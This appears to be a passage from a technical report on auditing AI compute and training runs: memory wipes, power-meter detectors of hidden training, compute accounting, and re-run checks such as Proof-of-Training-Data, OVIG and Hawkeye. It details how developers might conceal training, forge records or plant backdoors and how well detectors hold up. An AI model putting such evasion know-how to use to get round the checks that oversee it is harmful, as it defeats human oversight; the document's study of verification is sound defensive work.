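Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes first experiments on AI hardware. Sending enough random data to fill a rack with 500 TB of memory would take two to three hours over a fast link, so Amodo has the machine generate the data from a short seed. Each entry is a hash of earlier entries, and a machine that had discarded an entry would have to recompute many others to restore it. Two numbers determine whether the test is secure. One is q, the number of hashes the machine can compute before the time limit. The other is γ, the smallest number of hashes it needs to restore a missing entry.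 The test is secure if

q < γ

Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond. The processor it used for main memory computes 40.9 million hashes per second, so q was 40,900, and Amodo set γ to 65,536.

The firm wiped more than 1.9 GB of the 2 GB of main memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and then ran tests on a server with H200 chips. From these results, it estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a newer unit with four AI chips, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 TB of disk storage could take over 24 hours, because the disk the firm tested slowed sharply after the first 12 GB.

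A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a data centre's time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. How often the auditor needs a wipe depends on how quickly a developer can profit from secret work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, suggests wipes every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before the developer could finish uploading them to its inference servers. The essay lists such wipes among the measures that could probably delay secret training by at least a year if governments act early enough. Wipes this frequent are not yet possible because each one takes 43 minutes.

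The wipe has to fill all memory at the same time, or the developer could move its data from one device to the next. A small part always stays unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system to carry out the wipe. Amodo expects to get this part below 1 GB. If that is the amount per tray, 25,000 trays would retain up to 25 TB, enough for several full checkpoints of a model with 405 billion weights. An auditor of a large cluster would therefore also have to inspect the unwiped part.

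Memory challenges can also show what a machine contains. The auditor asks for random pieces of the model the machine is supposed to be running and times the replies. Working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even the fastest disks take several microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an auditor can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

### Reading the power meter

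All computation uses electricity, so an auditor can install its own meter outside the machines and compare the energy used with the work declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work this test could miss. In the worst case, it could miss 1.16 times as much work as the machine could do if it ran declared work at full capacity, so the meter would rule out almost nothing. This is because the energy used per operation varies widely, and the same electricity consumption is compatible with very different amounts of work. Extra restrictions lower the figure. It falls to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity, under the strictest set, which lets the auditor re-run the declared work under the observed conditions.

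The pattern of power consumption is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute simultaneously and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once per second. Power consumption rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that answer customers' requests have no such common rhythm. In October 2026, the same team published a way to find this rhythm in a whole facility's meter readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a data centre that claims that it only serves customers but secretly devotes most of its power to training.

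Their detector takes five minutes of readings, divides them into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the detector looks for a path from frame to frame that follows strong oscillations without large jumps in frequency. The score of a path is

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of frames

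Researchers use the same technique in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves. The detector raises an alarm if the best path scores higher than 99% of the readings taken when no large training run was under way.

When the developer did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, even when the rhythm drifted heavily. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter only needs to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second.

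Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of concealing the rhythm. Seven made little difference in nearly all settings. The strongest concealment they found hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But a training run lasts much longer than five minutes, and evidence accumulates. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of windows without a large training run that score at least as high, and turned it into a weight:

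weight = 1 / (2√p)

A window with a p of 0.01 has a weight of 5, and an unremarkable window with a p of 0.5 has a weight of 0.7. The auditor multiplies the weights and raises an alarm once the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with a weight of 5 are enough. If there is no hidden run and the windows are independent, the chance of an alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the auditor watches.

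With this method, the auditor caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would hardly help catch the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the evidence does not grow over time. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, an 87% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable only if the gain is less than about seven times the loss.

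In a trial with a small language model of 30 million weights, the concealment also increased the computation needed to train a model to the same quality by 93%. A developer who hid its training would therefore get only about half as much out of its chips. Tuning the training method to the concealment reduced the increase only slightly, to 81%. Nobody has measured this increase for a frontier model.

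The power readings in the study are simulated, because real data from large facilities are confidential. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had to construct the model of inference themselves. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, there will be more false alarms, and some honest work, such as answering a large batch of stored requests, does have a regular rhythm. They also acknowledge that concealment methods they didn't test may work better. And if a data centre is allowed to do some training, the auditor can't tell from the rhythm which run it belongs to or how large that run is.

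### Accounting for a whole company

Each tap or meter covers one data centre, but a developer spreads its work over many, some of them rented. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies account for all the computing they use. They want to slow AI progress by having companies move computing away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, such research takes up 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown. With one, it takes up 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

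Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would record the user, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the entry would also include the code, the data and links to any further jobs that the first one started, so an auditor could follow the chain of work. For inference, it would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the results. The company would convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It could then publish a breakdown every two weeks for an outside auditor to verify.

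The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it claims do not advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen want each project's chance of selection to be proportional to the computing it uses, so that a company can't hide one huge project among hundreds of tiny ones. If 10% of the computing in this category were really used for capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it, or a 45% chance if the share were 2%. The auditor would still have to recognise such a project from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define.

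Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error in these accounts to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. Without these measures, they consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Executives might lie, employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge, or a company might move work to outside computers missing from its database. The log also contains no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data, so an auditor can't inspect those records. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements have consequences, at first under California's AI safety law SB 53 and later in financial reports.

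An error of 6% is small enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research from one that uses 20%, but too large to rule out a secret training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, 6% of its computing is 60,000 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. A US executive order once required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

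## Re-running pieces of a training run

Accounts and meters can show how much computing a developer did. To find out whether a particular training run happened as recorded, the auditor has to repeat parts of it. Researchers have designed such checks since 2020 and built several working systems, though only for small models and fine-tuning.

### How to check one segment

Suppose the auditor's random draw selects a segment of 100 steps. The check then goes as follows:

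1. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends, the batches of data in between, the code and the settings. The auditor compares their hashes with the commitment.
2. The auditor loads the first checkpoint.
3. It trains for 100 steps on the recorded batches in the recorded order.
4. It compares the weights it arrives at with those in the second checkpoint.

On ordinary hardware, the two sets of weights differ slightly even if the developer is honest, so the auditor needs a measure of how far apart they are. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use

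error = gap between recorded and re-run end weights ÷ average distance moved

where the average covers the recorded segment and the re-run. If the weights moved 10 units in both and ended up 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. If the developer skipped the segment and filed the same checkpoint twice, the recorded weights did not move at all, and the error is 200%. The auditor accepts any error below its tolerance.

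A match shows that the second checkpoint follows from the first. It does not show where the first one came from.

### From poisoned data to rules for large training runs

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, described how an auditor could verify training to guard against poisoning, in which an attacker slips crafted examples into the training data to manipulate the model. The developer combines its settings, data order and checkpoints in a hash tree and signs the root. The auditor then repeats either the whole run or a random selection of segments. If the auditor repeats only a selection, the developer has to reveal only a small part of its data, but Berghoff warned that a small fraud would probably go undetected.

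In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning to settle disputes about who owns a model. A thief can copy the final weights but doesn't have the record of the training that produced them. In Shavit's summary, the auditor checks that the starting weights look random, re-runs several segments of training, and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

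Proof-of-Learning only has to make forging a record more expensive than honest training, because at that point a thief might as well train a model from scratch. A developer trying to hide a rule violation is harder to guard against, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to avoid detection. Shavit's 2023 plan for enforcing rules on large training runs therefore requires that the auditor be able to tell the original record from any other that leads to the same weights.

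Shavit left open how to achieve this with provable security, but suggested ways to make forgery harder. Every run would have to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed. This would prevent a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The developer would also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know what weights will result. Auditors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

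Other researchers soon forged records that passed the original Proof-of-Learning checks. Later designs leave the developer fewer choices to exploit, and in some the verifier checks every segment at least briefly or compares the re-run with the record in more detail.

### Tying the run to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call their version Proof-of-Training-Data. In it, the developer can't choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both follow from a seed that the developer computes from the dataset itself:

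seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number. The developer may choose r, so that the developer can train on the same data more than once. Public random number generators turn the seed into starting weights and a shuffled data order. The developer sets aside the last examples in that order as held-out data, which the model never trains on.

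Changing a single bit of one example changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and an unrelated order of examples. If the developer trained on a forbidden dataset but claimed to have used a harmless one, the real checkpoints would not match the starting weights and order derived from the harmless dataset. The developer could try other values of r, but each gives another random order, and with a large dataset there is practically no chance that any of them would match. The auditor needs only the hashes of the examples to recompute the seed.

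Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument rather than a proof. The argument fails for the simplest models, which end up with the same weights wherever they start. The seed also doesn't stop a developer from inserting undeclared examples between the declared ones.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The seed is useful only if the auditor can tell whether the checkpoints fit the data order. Re-running every segment would answer this, at the cost of the whole run. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper way, based on an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. Just after a model has trained on an example, it predicts that example slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. The advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

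memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example

where the loss is a number for how wrong the model's predictions are. In an honest record, a segment's examples show their largest jump in memorisation between the checkpoint before that segment and the checkpoint after it.

The auditor therefore takes 1% of the examples in each segment, runs both checkpoints on them without any training, and calculates each example's jump. If the model trained on these examples at that point, most of them should have a larger jump than the median for the whole dataset, compared with about half if the record is false. Out of 100 examples, 70 or more would exceed the median by chance about once in 25,000 audits.

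In a variation, the auditor estimates how much of a segment the developer skipped. The auditor first finds the jump size that a tenth of held-out examples fall below. Examples that the model trained on rarely fall below it, but a tenth of skipped examples do, because they behave like held-out data. If 5% of a segment's examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment (5% ÷ 10%).

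Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model it faded towards the end of training, when the optimizer moves the weights less, but it stayed clear in the largest. With GPT-2, the test for skipped data consistently distinguished honest segments from those missing just 5% of their data. Invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test even when their overall loss looked normal.

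Undeclared data is harder to find because the auditor can't test examples it doesn't know about. The memorisation test did not detect it even when a segment contained 50% more data than declared. But extra training can move the weights further, which makes the segment stand out from its neighbours. The smallest insertion that Choi and colleagues tried produced a visible spike. It added 5% extra data to a single segment, using code from GitHub, a different source.

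A segment covered about 490 million tokens, so the 5% is about 25 million tokens of undeclared text. Choi and colleagues did not look for the smallest detectable amount, and they expect modest additions to a few segments to go unnoticed. The 1,401 poisoned examples in the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier would total only 1.4 million tokens even if each were 1,000 tokens long. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect such backdoors.

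In the full procedure, the auditor applies the quick tests to every segment, then re-runs all the suspicious segments and a few random ones. The random ones are necessary because if a developer added data to every segment, none would stand out. The quick tests calculate losses for four samples, each the size of 1% of the training data. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same data, so the tests take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. Each re-run adds another 5.6% in the GPT-2 run, which has only 18 segments.

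### Testing the sampling formula

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how often random re-runs catch a false record. They designed their system for scientists who want to verify one another's results, and tested it on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In some of the experiments, a dishonest scientist stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. The auditor re-ran ten random segments of 50 steps each, which made up between 1.5% and 12% of a run. The formula from the section on sample sizes predicted the results fairly well:

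| Share of the run invented | Predicted share that passes | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49%, depending on the type of network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 false records passed. In 21 of these cases, the draw included no invented segment. In the other, the auditor re-ran a segment with 35 genuine steps followed by 15 invented ones, and the error stayed below the tolerance. The tolerance for this type of network had to be loose because GPUs don't repeat some of its operations exactly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried mislabelled data and gradients with reversed signs. This tampering affected every segment, and the re-runs caught all of it.

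SciCheck adds a statistical test of the whole run. The auditor trains its own model with the same settings and compares how the gradients behave at each step. This can reveal tampering that affects every step, if the tampering is strong enough. If someone reverses the sign of a share s of the gradient's entries, a statistic that measures how much the entries agree in direction falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so reversing 30% of them reduces it to 16%.

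The statistics were almost useless against invented records, which contained copies of genuine statistics. Given one invented and one honest run, no statistical detector identified the invented one more than 56% of the time. Adding the statistical test to the re-runs made no difference for two of the three types of network, and slightly worsened the results for the third because the test rejected some honest runs.

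The statistical test also uses most of the computing. The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, while re-running the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. A full reference run is not feasible for a frontier model, so only the re-runs could be used on one.

Nguyen and colleagues want the auditor to draw some of its segments after each pass through the data. The scientist can then delete the other checkpoints from that pass, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once the auditor has drawn its tenth and last segment, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Selecting each segment independently, with a fixed probability, would avoid this.

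### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A re-run exposes a false segment only if the auditor notices the difference at the end. The distance between two sets of weights is a single number, and it can stay small when a change is concentrated in a few weights. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead, in a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model.

The auditors re-run a segment, then give the re-run model and the recorded model the same batch of data and calculate each model's gradient. The gradient contains one number for every trainable weight, which determines how training would change that weight next. The auditors rank the differences between the two gradients by size and check them at many points in the ranking, such as the median and the 90th percentile. The difference at each point must stay below a limit. To set the limits, Su and colleagues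 repeated honest training on ten types of GPU, measured the differences and multiplied them by three.

OVIG was tested on the language model BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, about 25 million of which were trained. The simulated forms of cheating were dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing outdated updates, calculating with less precision than agreed, and altering the data. OVIG rejected every tampered segment that the auditors opened and no honest ones.

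Su and colleagues also simulated a cheat who knows OVIG's limits and pushes the model as far towards chosen wrong answers as they allow. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none under OVIG's limits. A check on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, also prevented the attack when segments were one step long, but 31% of attempts succeeded with 400 steps per segment, and all of them did with 2,000. Long segments save storage but require a more sensitive comparison.

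A version of the memorisation test had no effect on the attack, which fits Choi and colleagues' warning that small changes to the weights can escape their method. Testing the finished model would not have helped much either. In a related experiment, Su and colleagues changed ten chosen answers while the model's overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

OVIG's perfect score applies only to segments that the auditors open. In one of the settings that Su and colleagues consider practical, the auditors open 5% of the segments, so a single false segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The system therefore relies on deterring cheating with a deposit that the company loses if a check fails. In the example of a small fine-tuning job, the deposit has to be about $490 if the auditors open 5% of the segments, and about $2,440 if they open 1%. With segments of 2,000 steps, checking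 5% of them added 14.3% to the computing needed for the job, not counting the one-off work of setting the limits. The records took up about 50 GB, compared with 100 TB for segments of a single step.

### Re-running a few layers at a time

A frontier model is too large for a single chip, and its developer won't want to hand it over. Jin and colleagues, whose calculations for fine-tuning appeared earlier, address both problems in their system, AFTUNE. The auditor re-runs only a few of the model's layers for a few steps at a time. The provider records everything that passes between one group of layers and the next, including the gradients that flow back during training, so the auditor can repeat one block of the computation without the rest of the model.

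The re-run takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor at the provider's site. The provider can't tamper with what happens inside, and the client learns only whether the block matched. Training a whole model there would be far too slow, since even a small image model took about 31 times as long as usual.

The largest model Jin and colleagues tested was Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights. Keeping the records made its fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower, depending on block size. Re-running one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes, and a client can check many blocks in parallel. Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates with the sampling formula and did not measure them in trials.

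Storage could become a problem in longer runs. The records took up at least 179 GB for 2,048 training examples, or about 87 MB per example. At that rate, a run with 100 million examples would produce almost 9 PB of records.

| System | Models in the experiments | What the auditor checks | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Language models with 70 million to 1 billion weights | 1% of the data in every segment, plus re-runs of suspicious and random segments | Noticed 5% missing data, or 5% extra data from another source, in one segment | 1.3% of training, plus re-runs |
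| SciCheck | Networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights | Ten random segments, plus statistics of the whole run | Re-runs caught 51–69% of records with a tenth invented and all with half invented | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| OVIG | Four models, with about 25 million trainable weights in the largest | 5% of segments at random | Caught all tampered segments that auditors opened | 14.3% of training |
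| AFTUNE | Models with up to 14 billion weights | Random or targeted blocks, as many as the client wants | Calculated: 99.3% if the provider skips half the steps and the client checks 5% of blocks | Training 11–28% slower for the largest model, plus re-runs |

### Breaks between segments

Suppose the record of segment 5 ends with checkpoint A, and the record of segment 6 starts with a different checkpoint, B. In between, the developer secretly trained the model on forbidden data. Both records are accurate, so the auditor could re-run every recorded segment and find nothing wrong.

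The auditor therefore needs a *continuity rule*. Each segment must start with exactly the checkpoint that ended the previous one. The first checkpoint must be the declared starting point, and the last must be the model the developer presents as the result. The auditor only has to compare hashes to check this, so they can do it for the whole run instead of a sample.

Su and colleagues enforce the rule through the format of the record. The company commits to a single ordered list of checkpoints, and a segment is the stretch between two neighbours on the list, so each segment after the first starts where the previous one ended. The auditors compare the first and last checkpoints with the declared models before they draw a sample. Jin and colleagues apply the rule to layers as well as steps, so the output of one group of layers must be the input to the next. SciCheck doesn't have such a rule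 yet, and Nguyen and colleagues admit that a scientist could commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another.

A continuity rule stops a developer from hiding a break between two segments, so the developer has to place it inside one. That segment will fail if the auditor re-runs it, but as explained earlier, a random sample will probably miss a single false segment. Berghoff pointed out that the record of such a segment may state an ordinary number of steps when the developer took many more and used a large amount of poisoned data. Nobody can tell without re-running that segment.

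To catch rare breaks, the auditor needs tests that cover every segment. In a GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues created a record that switches from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed much more there than in any normal segment. The checkpoints after the switch also showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments, whereas checkpoints from an honest training run would still have shown some.

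Berghoff expected attackers to spread such a jump over several neighbouring segments to make it less obvious. But this makes more segments false, so a random sample is more likely to include one of them. A break that changes the weights only slightly is more dangerous, because it fits into one segment without an obvious jump.

Dividing the computation by layers also helps catch a break that affects the whole model. If a provider replaces all the layers of a model with 8 billion weights at a single step, every group of layers contains a false block. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking a random 20% of the blocks would then catch the replacement 87% of the time with four layers per block, and 98% with two. If each segment covered the whole model, a 20% sample would catch it only 20% of the time.

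### Kinds of training that remain untested

None of these papers reports a test on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers or actions and learns from the scores they receive. Developers use it to teach frontier models to reason and to work as agents, so an audit can't leave it out. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to it, because the developer can't compute a seed from data that does not exist yet. They can handle data that arrives in large batches by computing a new seed for each batch, but in reinforcement learning the data depends on the model's current weights. An auditor could still repeat the updates using a log of the model's answers, but would also have to verify that the model gave those answers at that stage and that the scores were correct.

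The papers also don't report tests on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference could change which subnetworks a token passes through, so honest re-runs might diverge more than they did in these experiments. The papers don't report tests on training spread over several sites either. There the auditor would probably also need a record of what the sites sent one another and when.

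These methods are also untested at frontier scale. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 29 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments, which Jin and colleagues fine-tuned but did not train from scratch. The largest model trained from scratch was a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, and Choi and colleagues ran only their quick tests on it.

An auditor also needs hardware that can repeat a segment, which may be impractical if the developer uses a very expensive or specialised cluster. In their preprint, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor would test those checkpoints in the same way, choose a shorter segment, and continue until the segment is small enough to repeat on its own machines. They leave this idea to future work. Each round would add another chance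 of missing a false step. If the auditor twice picks one of ten segments at random, it has only a 1% chance of ending up with the one that contains the false step.

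## When a re-run does not match the record

The order of additions affects a rounded sum, so honest re-runs on different chips give slightly different results. A mismatch is evidence of cheating only if rounding and accidents can't explain it.

### Why honest results differ

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show how much the order can matter, using three numbers in FP16, a common 16-bit format:

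(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 0

The exact value of the bracket in the second line is −65503, but FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds it to −65504 and the 1 disappears. In another example, two Nvidia chips multiply the same two short lists of numbers. The A100 gives 0.002, which is correct, and the L40S gives 0.

Donaghy and colleagues describe further differences between chips. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

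These differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights drifted further and further apart. A sampled check limits this drift because the auditor starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the differences can grow over only one segment.

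### Making the computation repeat exactly

If both sides add in the same order and round in the same way, an honest re-run matches to the last bit, and the auditor needs no tolerance. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that ordinary inference does not meet this condition. The company gave a model with 235 billion weights the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

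The cause was the number of requests the server was handling at once. It processes requests in batches, and its software splits sums differently for different batch sizes. With software that splits them the same way every time, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26, an increase of 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34% for the inference program SGLang.

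*LLM-42* (2026) suggests using the slower, repeatable software only for the requests that need it. In its test, running a whole batch of eleven requests on that software because one of them needed it cut the server's output by 56%. But this idea would help little in an audit, because the auditor draws its sample afterwards, so the developer has to make every answer repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is more promising. It concludes that ordinary inference software already gives repeatable results if the auditor knows the relevant conditions, such as the hardware and how the developer divided the work among chips. The developer would then have to record those conditions instead of slowing down its service.

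The reported overhead of making training deterministic varies widely. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and determinism added roughly 9% to 13% overhead. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, deterministic reduces speed by up to 38%. Its better scheduling makes the slowest part of this computation up to 1.28 times as fast.

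The slowdown can be larger in reinforcement learning, because one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them, and the two divide their work among GPUs differently. According to *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), making both programs add numbers in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91%. An audit would not need this shared order, because each program only has to match its own re-run.

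A computation that repeats exactly on one type of chip may give a different result on another. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifiable inference, therefore records the type of chip used for each answer and requires the re-run to use the same type. Donaghy and colleagues achieved exact matches across different chips, but this made training Open-1B about five times slower.

For a frontier run, the same type of chip is the more realistic choice. Su and colleagues consider exact replay difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, agree that it is rare, but point to Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model from 2022. Google built its training system so that resuming from any checkpoint gave identical results. If determinism added 10% to the cost of a $500 million run, the extra $50 million would be more than three times the cost of re-running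 3% of the computation.

### Copying the developer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let the developer and the auditor add numbers in different orders. Both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Their chips usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes the difference. Rounding can't do this when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 are nearly equal but round to 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

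This gave exact matches between all three types of GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

Storage is the main limitation. The developer can't predict which roundings the auditor will need, so the log contains an entry for every intermediate number. For GPT-2, the log took up 20 MB for a 512-token step. At the same rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would need more storage per token because it calculates more intermediate numbers.

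A dishonest developer could also choose the roundings that suit it best. If 20 roundings in a step could go either way, it could pick from 2²⁰ (about a million) slightly different results. But each comes from correct training on the declared data, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice.

Exact matching makes it easy to find where a dispute began. Both sides hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and continue until they reach the first checkpoint that doesn't match. In the original design, the auditor repeats the whole run, but the search also works within a sampled segment. For a segment of 100 steps, it takes about seven comparisons. A judge can then decide who is right by repeating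 only one step, and can penalise either the developer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false accusation.

Badash and colleagues avoid the log and the slower training. The developer trains as usual, and the auditor imitates the developer's chip on an ordinary processor. Nvidia does not fully document how its chips multiply matrices, so the team worked it out by testing them with carefully chosen inputs. To learn which products a chip adds first, they gave it a group of very large numbers that cancel out and some very small ones. If the large numbers don't affect the result, the chip must have added them together before adding the rest.

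Hawkeye's imitation matched three generations of Nvidia chips bit for bit in every test, including on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. It covers only matrix multiplication, so an auditor would also need to know how the software combines results within and between chips to repeat a full training step. It also runs on ordinary processors, which are far slower than GPUs. Hawkeye is therefore better suited to settling a dispute over one operation than to re-running whole segments.

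### Accepting small differences

Most of the systems in the previous section accept a small difference between the record and the re-run, but the limit is hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw predictions, while the same difference in the loss may indicate a serious error.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks inference by setting a separate error limit for each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. It uses two kinds of limits. One is the largest error that the rules of computer arithmetic allow, which an honest result can never exceed. The other comes from measurements on four types of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

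Simulated attackers who knew the limits then tried to change the model's answers without exceeding them. They never succeeded against the measured limits, which no honest result exceeded. Against the theoretical limits, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The system slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

### Why the auditor should keep a running total

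Yao and colleagues found that the small deviations they allow do not naturally add up to a wrong answer. Deviations have much more time to add up in training, because every step builds on all the earlier ones. Suppose an auditor lets each step's gradient deviate by 1% of the largest gradient that the system accepts. A developer who pushes the weights in the same direction by this amount for 10,000 steps has added the equivalent of 100 full-size gradients, even though each step would pass a check.

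Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) limit this total in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. Their system verifies that a company adds enough random noise during training to protect the people in its data. The company may be tempted to skip the noise because it makes the model worse. GPUs calculate the gradients, and a protected processor, like the one in AFTUNE, repeats a random tenth of the steps.

When the GPUs were honest, their results usually deviated very little from the processor's, but a few steps deviated ten times as much or more. A single tolerance would either stop honest runs at these steps or give a cheat the larger allowance at every step. The processor therefore treats each checked step in one of three ways:

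- **Small deviation:** The processor adds it to a running total, and stops training if the total exceeds a fixed budget.
- **Larger deviation:** The processor repeats the step with 64-bit numbers. If the GPU's result is close enough to this more precise one, the processor accepts the step but counts it, and stops training if there are too many such steps.
- **Deviation that remains too large:** The processor stops training immediately.

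A cheat controlling the GPUs can't tell in advance which steps the processor will check, so the total for the checked steps also limits what the cheat can hide in the others. In the language-model tests, which ran for roughly 5,600 to 15,000 steps, a cheat had at most a 5% chance of hiding more than the equivalent of 5.5 to 9.5 full-size gradients, depending on the model. The system made training 4% to 15% slower.

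An auditor who samples segments could keep a similar total of deviations, but would have to set a separate budget for each combination of chips and software. Longer runs would also need larger budgets because honest deviations add up, and a larger budget gives a cheat more room. How much harm a cheat could do within the budget depends on the cheat's goal. Ge and colleagues found that even 50 forged steps barely improved the company's model, but they did not test whether a few could plant a backdoor.

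### How often an honest developer fails

Suppose the auditor sets its tolerance so that an honest segment fails only once in 1,000 checks. If it makes 299 checks, the number needed for a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 26%

If one developer in ten cheats on this scale, 1,000 audits would raise an alarm for about 233 of the 900 honest developers and 96 of the 100 cheats, so about seven in ten alarms would be false.

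For the chance of a false alarm across the whole audit to fall to 1%, an honest segment could fail only about once in 30,000 checks. Loosening the tolerance that far would help cheats. It would also be hard to show that the rate is so low, because by the sampling formula the auditor would need about 90,000 honest re-runs without a failure to be 95% confident of it. Ge and colleagues aim for at most one false alarm in 1,000 complete runs, but they tested this on only one run that they had not used to set the limits.

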